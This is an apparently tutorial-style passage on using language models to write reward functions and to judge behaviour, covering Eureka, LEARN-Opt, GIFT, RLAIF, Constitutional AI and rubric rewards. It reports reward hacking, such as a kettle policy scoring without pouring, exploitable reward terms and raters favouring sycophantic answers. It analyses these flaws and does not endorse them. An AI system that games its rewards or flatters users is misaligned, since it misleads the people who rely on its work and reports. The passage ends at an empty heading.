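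A model can be highly accurate without distinguishing one principal from another. If 100 people give a robot the same instruction, and five of them don't mind if it breaks their vase because their houses are about to be demolished, a model that always answers "don't break it" is right in 95 cases.

The data processing inequality gives the general limit. Let $\theta$ be a principal's intent, $z$ everything the designer tells the model about that principal, and $m$ the model's answer. If the principal's own writing is not in the pretraining text, then

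$$I(\theta; m) \le I(\theta; z),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the average amount that learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Pretraining can make the model much better at interpreting $z$. It knows what a demolition is, and if someone mentions that the house is coming down next week, it can infer that the vase probably doesn't matter. It cannot find out about the demolition unless someone mentions it.

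$z$ may contain more than the principal expects. In another of Wen and colleagues' experiments, a base model with ICM labels identified which of two blog posts was by a man and which by a woman about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. People's writing evidently contains clues about them that other people miss, so a model could learn more from a few pages of a principal's writing than a human rater would. But a trait like gender only narrows the model's guess to what people with that trait usually want.

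Much of what principals want falls in between, including the norms of a small community, a company's house style, or views that changed after the model's training ended. Young expects AI feedback to fail on values that are rare in the training text and recommends human feedback for them. Young also supposes, without measuring it, that pretraining is enough in 95% of cases. The true share must depend heavily on the task. It is probably high for checking whether a robot has broken something, and close to zero for choosing poems for one reader who hasn't said what she likes.

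## Language models that write the reward function

A language model that has learned from text that people want their vases intact can put that knowledge into a reward function before the robot starts training. The designer describes the task in a sentence and tells the model what the robot's software can measure. The model writes a reward function in code, the robot trains on it, and a person or a program checks the result and asks the model for a better reward function. Information about what the principal wants can enter at any of these steps, and which step it enters at matters a good deal.

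### Early systems

Instructions to robots usually describe outcomes. People ask a robot to stand up, and they don't ask it to apply 15 newton-metres to its hip motor. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, argue that it should therefore be easier to translate an instruction into a reward than into motor commands. Their reward has a fixed form:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

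Each term $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The function $n_i$ turns that distance into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. For body height $h$, the term is $h - \psi$.

Engineers wrote the list of reward terms, and the language model could not reward anything that list didn't cover. A first call to the model fills in a template to describe the motion in words, and a second call turns the description into targets and weights. A planner then works out the robot's movements directly from the reward, so there is no policy to train and a user can watch the result and correct it straight away. With GPT-4 as the language model, the system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model combined ready-made skills. When a task was to face the sunrise or the sunset, the model supplied the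 direction, which the instruction left out.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the language model can write any code for the reward function instead of working from a fixed list. It first reads a description of the environment as Python classes, which name the robot's parts, the objects and their measurable properties. Software runs the code and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. This feedback cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the model's code did about as well as or better than policies trained on experts' code.

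After each training run, a user watches a video of the robot and comments on it. Xie and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet without saying that it should pull the handle and not the edge of the door, which it might damage. A model could probably guess that preference. They also told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, without saying which way up it should be. They then commented that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward function fixed the problem. Because Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, the experiment shows that the model can act on a correction but not whether ordinary users would notice what needs correcting.

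### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person watching the video with a number. Let $M$ be the environment, $R$ a piece of reward code, $\mathcal A_M(R)$ the policy that results from training on it, and $F$ a *task score* that people supply. Eureka looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F\big(\mathcal A_M(R)\big).$$

Even when a task already has a score, a separate reward can help, because many task scores are hard to learn from. In one task, two robot hands have to throw an object from one to the other, and the score is 1 if the object ends up within 0.03 of its target and 0 otherwise. A robot that starts with random movements may never score a 1. A useful reward gives partial credit, for example for moving the fingertips closer to the object.

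The search has five steps:

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that defines what the robot observes. The model receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards, but no example of a finished reward.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently. Each has to report its components separately as well as their total.
3. Eureka trains a policy on each function that runs, and measures $F$.
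4. It keeps the function with the highest score and records how $F$ and each component changed during training.
5. The model reads that function and those records, and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions, for a total of up to 400. The large batches protect against bugs that stop a function from running. If each function had only a 25% chance of running, the chance that all 16 failed would be $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%. In every environment tested, at least one function in the first batch ran.

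Step 4 includes the records because a score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. The prompt includes some rules for reading them. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward function. If a component hardly changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or discard it. If one component is much larger than the rest, the model should scale it down. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and left only the task score, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

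One of their printed examples concerns a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first reward counted only closeness to the target and led to a score of 9.29. The model then added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, and the score rose to 10.43. For a speed $\omega$ above 5, the amount subtracted is

$$\exp\big(-10(\omega - 5)\big).$$

The penalty is backwards because it shrinks as the spin gets faster, from about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to about 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The score may have risen by luck, since each candidate was trained only once, or the odd penalty may have helped for some other reason. Either way, the search keeps whatever raises $F$, even if the code does not match its comments.

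### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, using GPT-4, on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with the benchmarks' own, which were written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report in the abstract that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

The 83% figure seems to count ties as wins. The body of the paper describes Eureka as equal to or better than the human rewards on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The 52% is an average of scores on a scale where 1 matches the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 because a few tasks had extremely large gains. The results come from the best of the five searches.

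The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. But Eureka could also try hundreds of functions against the same score that decided the final comparison, while the human rewards stayed as published. Still, it is hard to attribute all of the gains to selection. Eureka's reward, combined with training in two stages, taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen for many cycles in a row, which Ma and colleagues present as a first. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% with the human reward to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter for a task but are less good at combining them into a reward.

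### The task score carries the intent

People wrote $F$ for all 29 tasks, and it is used to compare every candidate. In the kettle task, for example, the robot is supposed to pour water from the kettle into the bucket, but the score is 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. A policy that holds the spout there and pours nothing gets full marks, so a 91% success rate is no evidence that any water reached the bucket.

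The description can even contradict the score. For a task named DoorCloseInward, Eureka received an official description in which a closed door has to be opened. Whether the model wrote its rewards for opening the door or for closing it, the score determined which rewards were kept.

A search of this kind can also discard reward terms that correctly reflect what people want. Suppose $F$ counts the items that a floor-clearing robot removes. One of the model's 16 functions includes a penalty for breakage, and its policy clears nine items intact. Another has no such penalty, and its policy clears ten items and breaks two. Eureka keeps the second function. People don't want their things broken, but the search drops the penalty because nobody included breakage in the score. The model mainly contributes to the final reward a way of reaching a goal that people have already measured.

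Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task score may not match what people want, and tested a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replace the automatic records. The task was to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, with distance covered as the original score. One reward produced a gait with the torso very low, which the person compared to a duck's walk. The next made the robot hop on one foot. The model then dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. A large majority of 20 students preferred the resulting gait to the original Eureka robot's, although it was a bit slower and selection by distance covered would have rejected it.

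### Letting the model write the score as well

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, review several successors to Eureka. CARD adds a component that analyses the robot's trajectories and passes its findings to the model that writes the code. Auto MC-Reward, built for the game Minecraft, has a critic check each function. ORSO saves computing time by giving more training to promising candidate reward functions. ProgressCounts has the model write a function that estimates how far the task has advanced, instead of a full reward. They report that the methods they review still depend on a human-supplied measure of success or on human feedback. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continue this line of work.

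Their own system, LEARN-Opt, tries to do without either. The model writes eight candidate rewards from a plain-language description of the robot and the goal. After the policies have trained, the model proposes a way to measure success, writes it as code and uses it to rank the candidates. It does this three times, producing three separate "analyzers" that choose a winner by majority vote. The model then revises the winner, as in Eureka.

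Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a current version of Eureka ten times each on five tasks. The table gives results for three of the tasks, measured on training runs with random seeds that were not used in the search. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Reward | Ant robot: forward speed | Humanoid: forward speed | Cabinet: share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | 7.04 | 5.79 | 0.36 |
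| Eureka, average of ten | 5.55 | 3.99 | 0.07 |
| Eureka, best of ten | 7.82 | 5.90 | 0.26 |
| LEARN-Opt, average of ten | 5.30 | 4.46 | 0.15 |
| LEARN-Opt, best of ten | 8.07 | 5.42 | 0.52 |
| LEARN-Opt with human metrics, average of ten | 7.01 | 4.53 | 0.16 |

The average run of either system did worse than the default reward, which suggests that a single search can't be relied on to beat it. This doesn't refute the original Eureka results, because Cardenoso and Caarls used a small, cheap model (GPT-4.1 nano), half as many candidates per round and a different simulator.

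LEARN-Opt's best runs are impressive for a system with no human metric, but Cardenoso and Caarls used metrics they had defined themselves to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without such a metric would get results closer to the average. Supplying human metrics during the search raised the ant robot's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation from 2.50 to 0.41, so the human metrics evidently contained information that the model's own metrics lacked.

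The written descriptions also helped define success. The one for balancing a pole on a cart defines keeping the pole upright with the phrase "this means when the pole angle is zero", which is nearly a metric already. For a goal that is harder to measure, such as a tidy room, the model would have to supply its own criterion for success. If it misread the instruction, it could easily make the same mistake in both the reward and the test of the reward, and the policy would pass. A majority vote among three analyzers can correct a random error by one of them, but probably not a misreading they all share because they use the same model and description.

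### Taking the intent from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what she wants. *GIFT*, by Amin, Dennler and Bobu, starts with a robot that learns a reward from demonstrations, such as someone packing a paintbrush for an art class. The reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is $\theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists features such as the gripper's distance to each object. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most likely under the formula of Jeon and colleagues, with trajectories as the options.

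A reward learned this way is of little use when the objects change. If the robot now finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber, comparing images would match the scrubber to the paintbrush, and comparing names would match the toothbrush to it. GIFT uses a language model instead. It first gives the model the demonstrations and some trajectories that the person did not prefer, and the model describes the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model identifies which of them serve the same purpose under that intent. The robot then computes its reward with the clay in place of the paintbrush and treats the toothbrush as a distraction.

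Here the reward weights come from the person's demonstrations, and the language model only transfers them to new objects. It never writes the reward, although Amin and colleagues cite other methods in which it proposes the features. A person with unusual wishes would give different demonstrations and could therefore get a different reward, whereas a model judging poems for an unknown reader could not adjust to that reader's wishes.

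Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with over 50 objects in total. They measured how often the reward ranked the better of two new trajectories higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. One of the weaker methods used the same language model without the inferred intent, so the demonstrations contributed to GIFT's performance. In simulation, however, the "human" demonstrations came from a known reward rather than from people.

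They also give a bound on the error. Let $K$ be the similarity between a new state and its stand-in, from 0 to 1. If the reward changes by at most $L(1-K)$ between similar states, the total error over a trajectory is at most

$$L \sum_t (1 - K_t).$$

In practice, GIFT uses yes-or-no judgements. When the model accepts a match, $K$ is 1 and the bound is zero, which assumes that the model was right.

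The language model can easily misjudge how general an intent is. Packing a paintbrush is consistent with both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but the clay belongs in the bag only under the first. Amin and colleagues list this among the limitations, noting that the model's level of abstraction varies unpredictably and that GIFT cannot abstain when it is uncertain. They propose that a later version ask the user.

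### A reward for the floor-clearing robot

The weights in a reward are easy to get wrong even when every term is there. A model asked to write a reward for the floor-clearing robot might produce this:

```python
def compute_reward(cleared, broken, bumps):
    clearing = 1.0 * cleared    # items off the floor
    breakage = -0.5 * broken    # items broken
    bumping  = -0.1 * bumps     # collisions with furniture
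    return clearing + breakage + bumping
```

Training on this reward function will favour rough handling, even though the function looks sensible and penalises breakage. Suppose that in ten minutes a careful robot clears 12 items, breaks none and bumps into the furniture twice, while a rough one clears 20 items, breaks four of them and bumps into the furniture ten times. The careful robot earns $12 - 0.2 = 11.8$, and the rough one earns $20 - 2 - 1 = 17$.

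| Penalty per broken item | Careful robot | Rough robot | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 17.0 | Breaking things |
| 1.0 | 11.8 | 15.0 | Breaking things |
| 1.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | Neither |
| 5.0 | 11.8 | −1.0 | Care |

Rough handling earns more reward overall whenever the penalty per breakage is smaller than the extra reward it brings divided by the number of extra breakages. Here that threshold is $7.2/4 = 1.8$, but it can change during training. If the rough robot learns to clear 32 items with the same damage, while the careful one stays at 12, the threshold rises to 4.8. A penalty of 3 would discourage rough handling at first but not later.

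A penalty can also be too large. At 100 points per breakage, picking up an item with a 2% chance of breaking earns one point but loses two on average, so the robot learns to leave it on the floor.

The weight on damage should reflect how much tidiness the owner would give up to avoid it. A language model can supply the weight's negative sign, because people generally share the preference against damage. But the size of the weight depends on how much this owner values her things and how much she minds a messy floor, and "tidy up the living room" reveals very little about either.

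### What reading the code can catch

A big advantage of the floor-clearing reward is that anyone can find the 0.5. The designer can also test the function before the robot moves, by calling it on the two made-up episodes and checking that the careful one scores higher. The check takes almost no time, and the function fails it. The designer could run the same test on a reward model trained on ratings, but if that model failed, there would be no line to correct.

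Readable code makes other errors visible. In the humanoid experiment, a component with the comment "Reward for alternating leg movements" added the absolute difference between two joint readings at each moment. A robot can collect this bonus by always holding its legs in the same uneven position, which may be one reason the humanoid ended up hopping. Ma and colleagues also print a human reward beside Eureka's for a task in which two hands push two blocks to two goals. The human code is cluttered with disabled lines from earlier attempts, while Eureka's is short and labelled clearly enough for a reader to see that it tracks the position of only one object.

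Once training starts, the reward code stays the same. It gives equal rewards for equal measurements, and the robot cannot raise its score by writing or displaying something persuasive. This approach also takes less compute, because Eureka needs the language model only between training runs, whereas a model that scores behaviour directly has to run for every attempt it judges.

However, reading a reward function is a poor way to predict the behaviour it will produce. Some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the human rewards for the same task, so they tended to be high where the human reward was low, yet the policies trained on them got better task scores. An expert who compared the two functions on paper might well have rejected the better one. The humanoid's rewards also looked reasonable at each revision, and the person discovered the duck walk by watching it.

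The more serious weakness is that reward code can use only what the software measures. Eureka's prompt includes the rule "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables". Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor results on the cabinet task to a gap between the goal and the information in the source code it was given. A simulator for the floor-clearing robot might record positions and contact forces but have no variable for "broken". Even if the language model had correctly inferred that breakage matters, it would have to write a substitute, such as a penalty for contact forces above some limit. A robot that gently nudged a vase off a shelf would avoid this penalty. A camera would show the broken pieces, but the reward function doesn't take images as input.

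## Language models that judge behaviour

A model judge given a written account or pictures of what the robot did can detect a broken vase even when the robot's software has no variable for breakage. The designer only has to describe what she wants in words.

### An early test with GPT-3

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to judge an agent's behaviour. In each prompt, they gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective and an account of what the agent did, then asked whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

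One of the three tasks was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The agent played the responder on behalf of users with different ideas of an unfair offer. For example, one user would reject anything under 30% of the money, and another anything under 60%. The prompt never stated the threshold. It contained either ten example decisions, each marked as desirable or undesirable, or one example with a short explanation.

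The next task used four simple two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt contained the name of a well-known objective, such as equal rewards for both players, but no examples. In the last task, the agent negotiated over books, hats and balls in a style such as "stubborn" or "versatile". The prompt conveyed the style through three example negotiations with explanations.

Kwon and colleagues wrote a hidden formula for each objective and used it as the true reward. For instance, they defined a stubborn negotiator as one who keeps repeating the same proposal. When the prompt contained examples, the baseline was a small classifier trained on the same examples. For the two-player games, the baseline was GPT-3 prompted without the objective.

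| Task | Correct rewards: baseline | Correct rewards: GPT-3 | Correct behaviour: baseline | Correct behaviour: GPT-3 | Correct behaviour: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the two-player games, GPT-3 judged the agents' behaviour, but the agents did better than GPT-3 because they only had to find one correct outcome, while GPT-3 got no credit for a list that included a wrong one.

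The classifier matched GPT-3 on the Ultimatum Game when both had ten examples. GPT-3 did better when its prompt contained a single example, but this advantage depended on the explanation included with the example. Without the explanation, the accuracy of GPT-3's rewards fell by about 32% on average. A single rejected offer is consistent with many thresholds, and the explanation conveys the user's private intent by indicating which feature of the offer mattered to them.

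The "versatile" style shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge. The classifier's rewards were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but only because it rejected 96% of negotiations, most of which were not versatile. An agent that is almost never rewarded has little to learn from, and the agent trained on the classifier's rewards did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's.

To save money, Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's judgements for the first two tasks in advance and reused them. The agent could only accept or reject an offer, or choose among four outcomes, so all the behaviour GPT-3 had to judge was known beforehand. The agent had a wider range of choices in the negotiation task.

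They also asked ten people to choose a negotiating style or suggest their own, such as "polite", and to explain whether three sample negotiations showed it. On a five-point scale for matching the style, these users gave agents trained on their examples an average of 3.7, compared with 1.6 for agents trained with the labels reversed. The examples clearly influenced the judge, although an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline. The user states the intent, and GPT-3 has to interpret "polite" in a negotiation unlike any of the three samples.

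### From two responses to a reward

When the policy is itself a language model, the judge usually compares two responses instead of giving a yes or no to one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a standard version of AI feedback:

1. The starting policy writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$.
2. The judge receives instructions or a principle, followed by the prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. The text stops where the number of the better response should come next.
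3. Software reads the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the judge assigns to "1" and "2", and turns them into a preference for $y_1$:

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}.$$

4. The judge compares the responses again in the opposite order, and the software averages the two preferences for $y_1$ to get $\bar p$.
5. A reward model $\hat r$ learns to reproduce these preferences by minimising

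$$-\bar p \,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big) - (1-\bar p)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_2) - \hat r(x,y_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the loss for the Bradley-Terry model, with the judge's probabilities in place of a person's choices.

6. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Suppose a judge reads written records of the floor-clearing robot's careful attempt (12 items cleared, none broken) and its rough one (20 cleared, four broken). Under the principle, the judge should pick the attempt the owner would be happier to come home to. With the careful attempt listed first, the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.3 and "2" a log-probability of −1.7, so the preference for the careful attempt is $\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$. With the careful attempt listed second, the log-probabilities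 are −1.0 for "1" and −0.6 for "2", so the preference is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. The average over the two orders is 0.70.

For this pair alone, the reward model's loss is smallest when the careful attempt scores $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ points higher than the other. If the designer had rounded the 70% up to 100%, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the reward model would learn a much bigger gap than the judge's answer supports.

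Training can still turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose the starting policy makes only these two attempts, and makes them equally often. The best policy under the penalised objective then favours the careful attempt by odds of $\exp(0.85/\beta)$ to 1.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds of the careful attempt | Share of careful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
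| 0.1 | about 4,900 to 1 | over 99.9% |

Lee and colleagues used a penalty equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.05. Training usually stops before the theoretical optimum, but a judge that gives one behaviour only a 70% chance of being better can still produce a policy that almost always shows that behaviour.

Order effects can be large. Lee and colleagues' largest judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but it leaves the reward model nothing to learn from if the judge responds only to position. For example, a judge that always puts 80% on the response listed first averages 50% for every pair.

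The largest judge agreed with human raters on 78% of pairs of summaries, while human raters agree with one another on about 73–77%. Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the rater had been confident, which probably made the test easier. Asking the judge to reason before answering usually raised agreement slightly. Adding example judgements to the prompt lowered agreement on summaries, to about 70% with eight examples.

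### Scores without a reward model

As the policy changes, its responses look less and less like those the reward model learned from, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. Their alternative is to have the judge score every new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average over all ten scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y),$$

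which they then rescale to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts 50% on a score of 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 9 gives an average of 7.7, or about 0.49 after rescaling.

People preferred summaries from the directly scored policy to those from a policy trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues trained both policies with their smallest judge, which they chose to limit the computation needed for direct scoring.

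A judge's scores may also imply different preferences from its comparisons. According to *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), both human and AI annotators rated pairs of responses in ways that disagreed with their own rankings of the same pairs in 60% of cases. The choice between scores and comparisons can therefore change what the policy learns, even if the judge and the principle stay the same.

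### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "RL from AI feedback" in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, using no human labels for harmfulness.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with an assistant that had been trained only on human ratings of helpfulness and would comply with harmful requests. In the supervised stage, the assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time in light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A base model was then trained on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

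In the reinforcement learning stage, the resulting model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate judge chose between them in a multiple-choice format. Each comparison used one principle from another set of 16, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

| What went into training | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | People |
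| 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness | The judge model |
| 42,496 prompts designed to provoke harm | People |
| 140,335 more prompts of that kind | A base model |
| Criticisms and rewritten answers | The assistant trained on human helpfulness ratings |
| Principles and example judgements | Researchers |

In the main version, the judge was a base model guided by a few example judgements in its prompt. In another version, the judge reasoned step by step before answering. Bai and colleagues used the assistant trained on helpfulness ratings for that version because it wrote better reasoning, so human ratings had shaped the judge, though only ratings of helpfulness. In both versions, human helpfulness ratings had also shaped the criticisms and rewritten answers that the policy started from, and the final reward model combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for harmlessness.

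When the judge reasoned first, its reasoning usually ended by naming an answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy's responses became more extreme. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. When the judge answered directly, its own probabilities worked much better than rounded ones.

People rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems, because the instructions to raters had changed. The raters who supplied the older harmlessness labels chose the more harmless response, which was often evasive. Those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the older data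 probably taught the assistant trained on human labels to be evasive. The assistant trained on AI labels may have won partly because its training goal was closer to what the final raters were told to prefer.

Bai and colleagues stated their intent in a few sentences, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. This gave the judge a lot of discretion in deciding what a wise and friendly person would say in each of more than 180,000 cases. The researchers kept some control because they could rewrite the principles. When over-trained assistants became too harsh or began adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts, the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

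### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show how well AI labels work in place of human ones. Lee and colleagues compared them directly by training two policies from the same starting model, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and asking people to judge the results. The starting model had only had *supervised fine-tuning*, or training to imitate example responses. The model that produced the AI labels had also had supervised training to follow instructions, but no reinforcement learning.

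| Comparison | People's verdict | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
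| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless responses after AI feedback | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless responses after human feedback | 76% | 78% |

AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on the first two tasks and better on harmlessness, and Lee and colleagues estimate that it cost less than a tenth as much. With both kinds of feedback, the policy learned to write longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. Adjusting for length removed more than half of each policy's apparent gain on summaries.

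The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% compared with 79% on summaries), but the resulting policies performed equally well. In another test, the less accurate of two AI-trained reward models produced the better policy. A judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of examples is therefore only a rough guide to how useful the judge will be in training. Lee and colleagues also trained a policy on human and AI labels together, and it did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

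These tasks mostly concern shared intent, so the results don't show that an AI judge could replace a rater who knows something unusual about the principal.

### How much comes from a stronger judge

In many systems, the judge is a more capable model than the one that wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this mismatch explains much of the gain from AI feedback. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations in the popular ShareGPT dataset, while developers often used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge.

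They fine-tuned several open models on the GPT-3.5 demonstrations for 10% of the prompts and used the remaining 90% for feedback from GPT-4. Instead of fitting a reward model, they used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the policy $\pi$ on each pair by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

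where $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ the one it rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but a response's score is now $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the policy has become to write it.

Feedback from GPT-4 improved most of the models substantially, often raising the share of their responses preferred over an older model's by more than 10 percentage points. But the models did as well or better without feedback when Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the demonstrations. Adding GPT-4's feedback to those demonstrations brought little or no further improvement. The results were similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

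The evaluation should have favoured AI feedback, because it used the same judge model and prompt as training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the comparisons contained too few good responses. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible responses, in which the teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Learning from comparisons between its own responses improves the student, but it remains well below the teacher because the judge can only choose among the responses the student produces.

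Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher in their abstract, but "partially" in their discussion. The second claim fits the evidence better. The effect of feedback also depended on the model being trained. A small Llama model gained little, even from comparisons of responses by a better model. They do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people find it much easier to choose a good answer than to write one.

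This objection does not affect Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels, because both policies started from the same model. It does affect how to interpret the policies' gains over that model, since the main judge was much larger than the policy. But a stronger judge can't explain the result of one of their direct-scoring experiments, in which the judge and the starting policy were the same model and people preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time.

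A language model that has learned what a good answer looks like can show this by writing one or choosing one. When the task is to judge a robot's behaviour, the model may only be able to choose. It may be unable to demonstrate how to clear a floor without breaking anything, but it can still identify from a record of the robot's behaviour that the robot has done so.

### Rubrics

A single preference between two responses doesn't show what the judge objected to. According to Lambert, AI feedback began with such preferences, and developers later used the same sort of judge to evaluate finished models and then to apply *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. The judge checks each criterion separately, and software combines the results into a score. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks that have no fixed check for whether an answer is right.

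Language models that judge behaviour can also supplement a fixed check. A reward that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning. It also describes a training method that uses fixed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

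Often a language model writes the rubric too. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the model a question and a reference answer and asks for criteria with weights, sorted into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfalls. For a parent who asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby, the rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
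| Tells the parent to get medical help today | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why a fever is more serious at this age | Important | 3 |
| Does not suggest waiting to see if the fever passes | Pitfall | 2 |
| Keeps the answer short | Optional | 1 |

A short, well-explained answer that advises waiting meets the criteria worth 3 points and 1 point, so a simple weighted sum gives it 4 out of 11, or 0.36. The prompt defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but this dangerous answer still scores higher than a refusal that earns only the 2 points for not suggesting a wait. To enforce the definition, the designer would have to set the score to zero whenever an essential criterion fails.

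The intent comes from whoever wrote the question and the reference answer. A model interprets that intent when writing the rubric, and a judge then interprets each criterion when applying it. A criterion such as "tells the parent to get medical help today" gives the judge less discretion than a broad principle would, because it leaves little to interpret. The model that selects the criteria and sets their weights now has much of that discretion.

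A designer can also estimate the weights from data. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used labels from GPT-3.5 to train a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality and toxicity. The reward combined their scores, for example as a weighted sum. People preferred a Llama model trained this way by a large margin over a version trained with a single preference model. Surprisingly, the method of combining the scores made little difference, and even taking the lowest score worked about as well as a weighted sum.

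When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, avoiding sycophancy was the only principle to get a negative weight. The human raters had tended to prefer responses that flattered the user or agreed with them. This preference would have been hard to see in a single reward model, but here Williams could change the weight with a small loss of agreement with the human data.

### A constitution with adjustable weights

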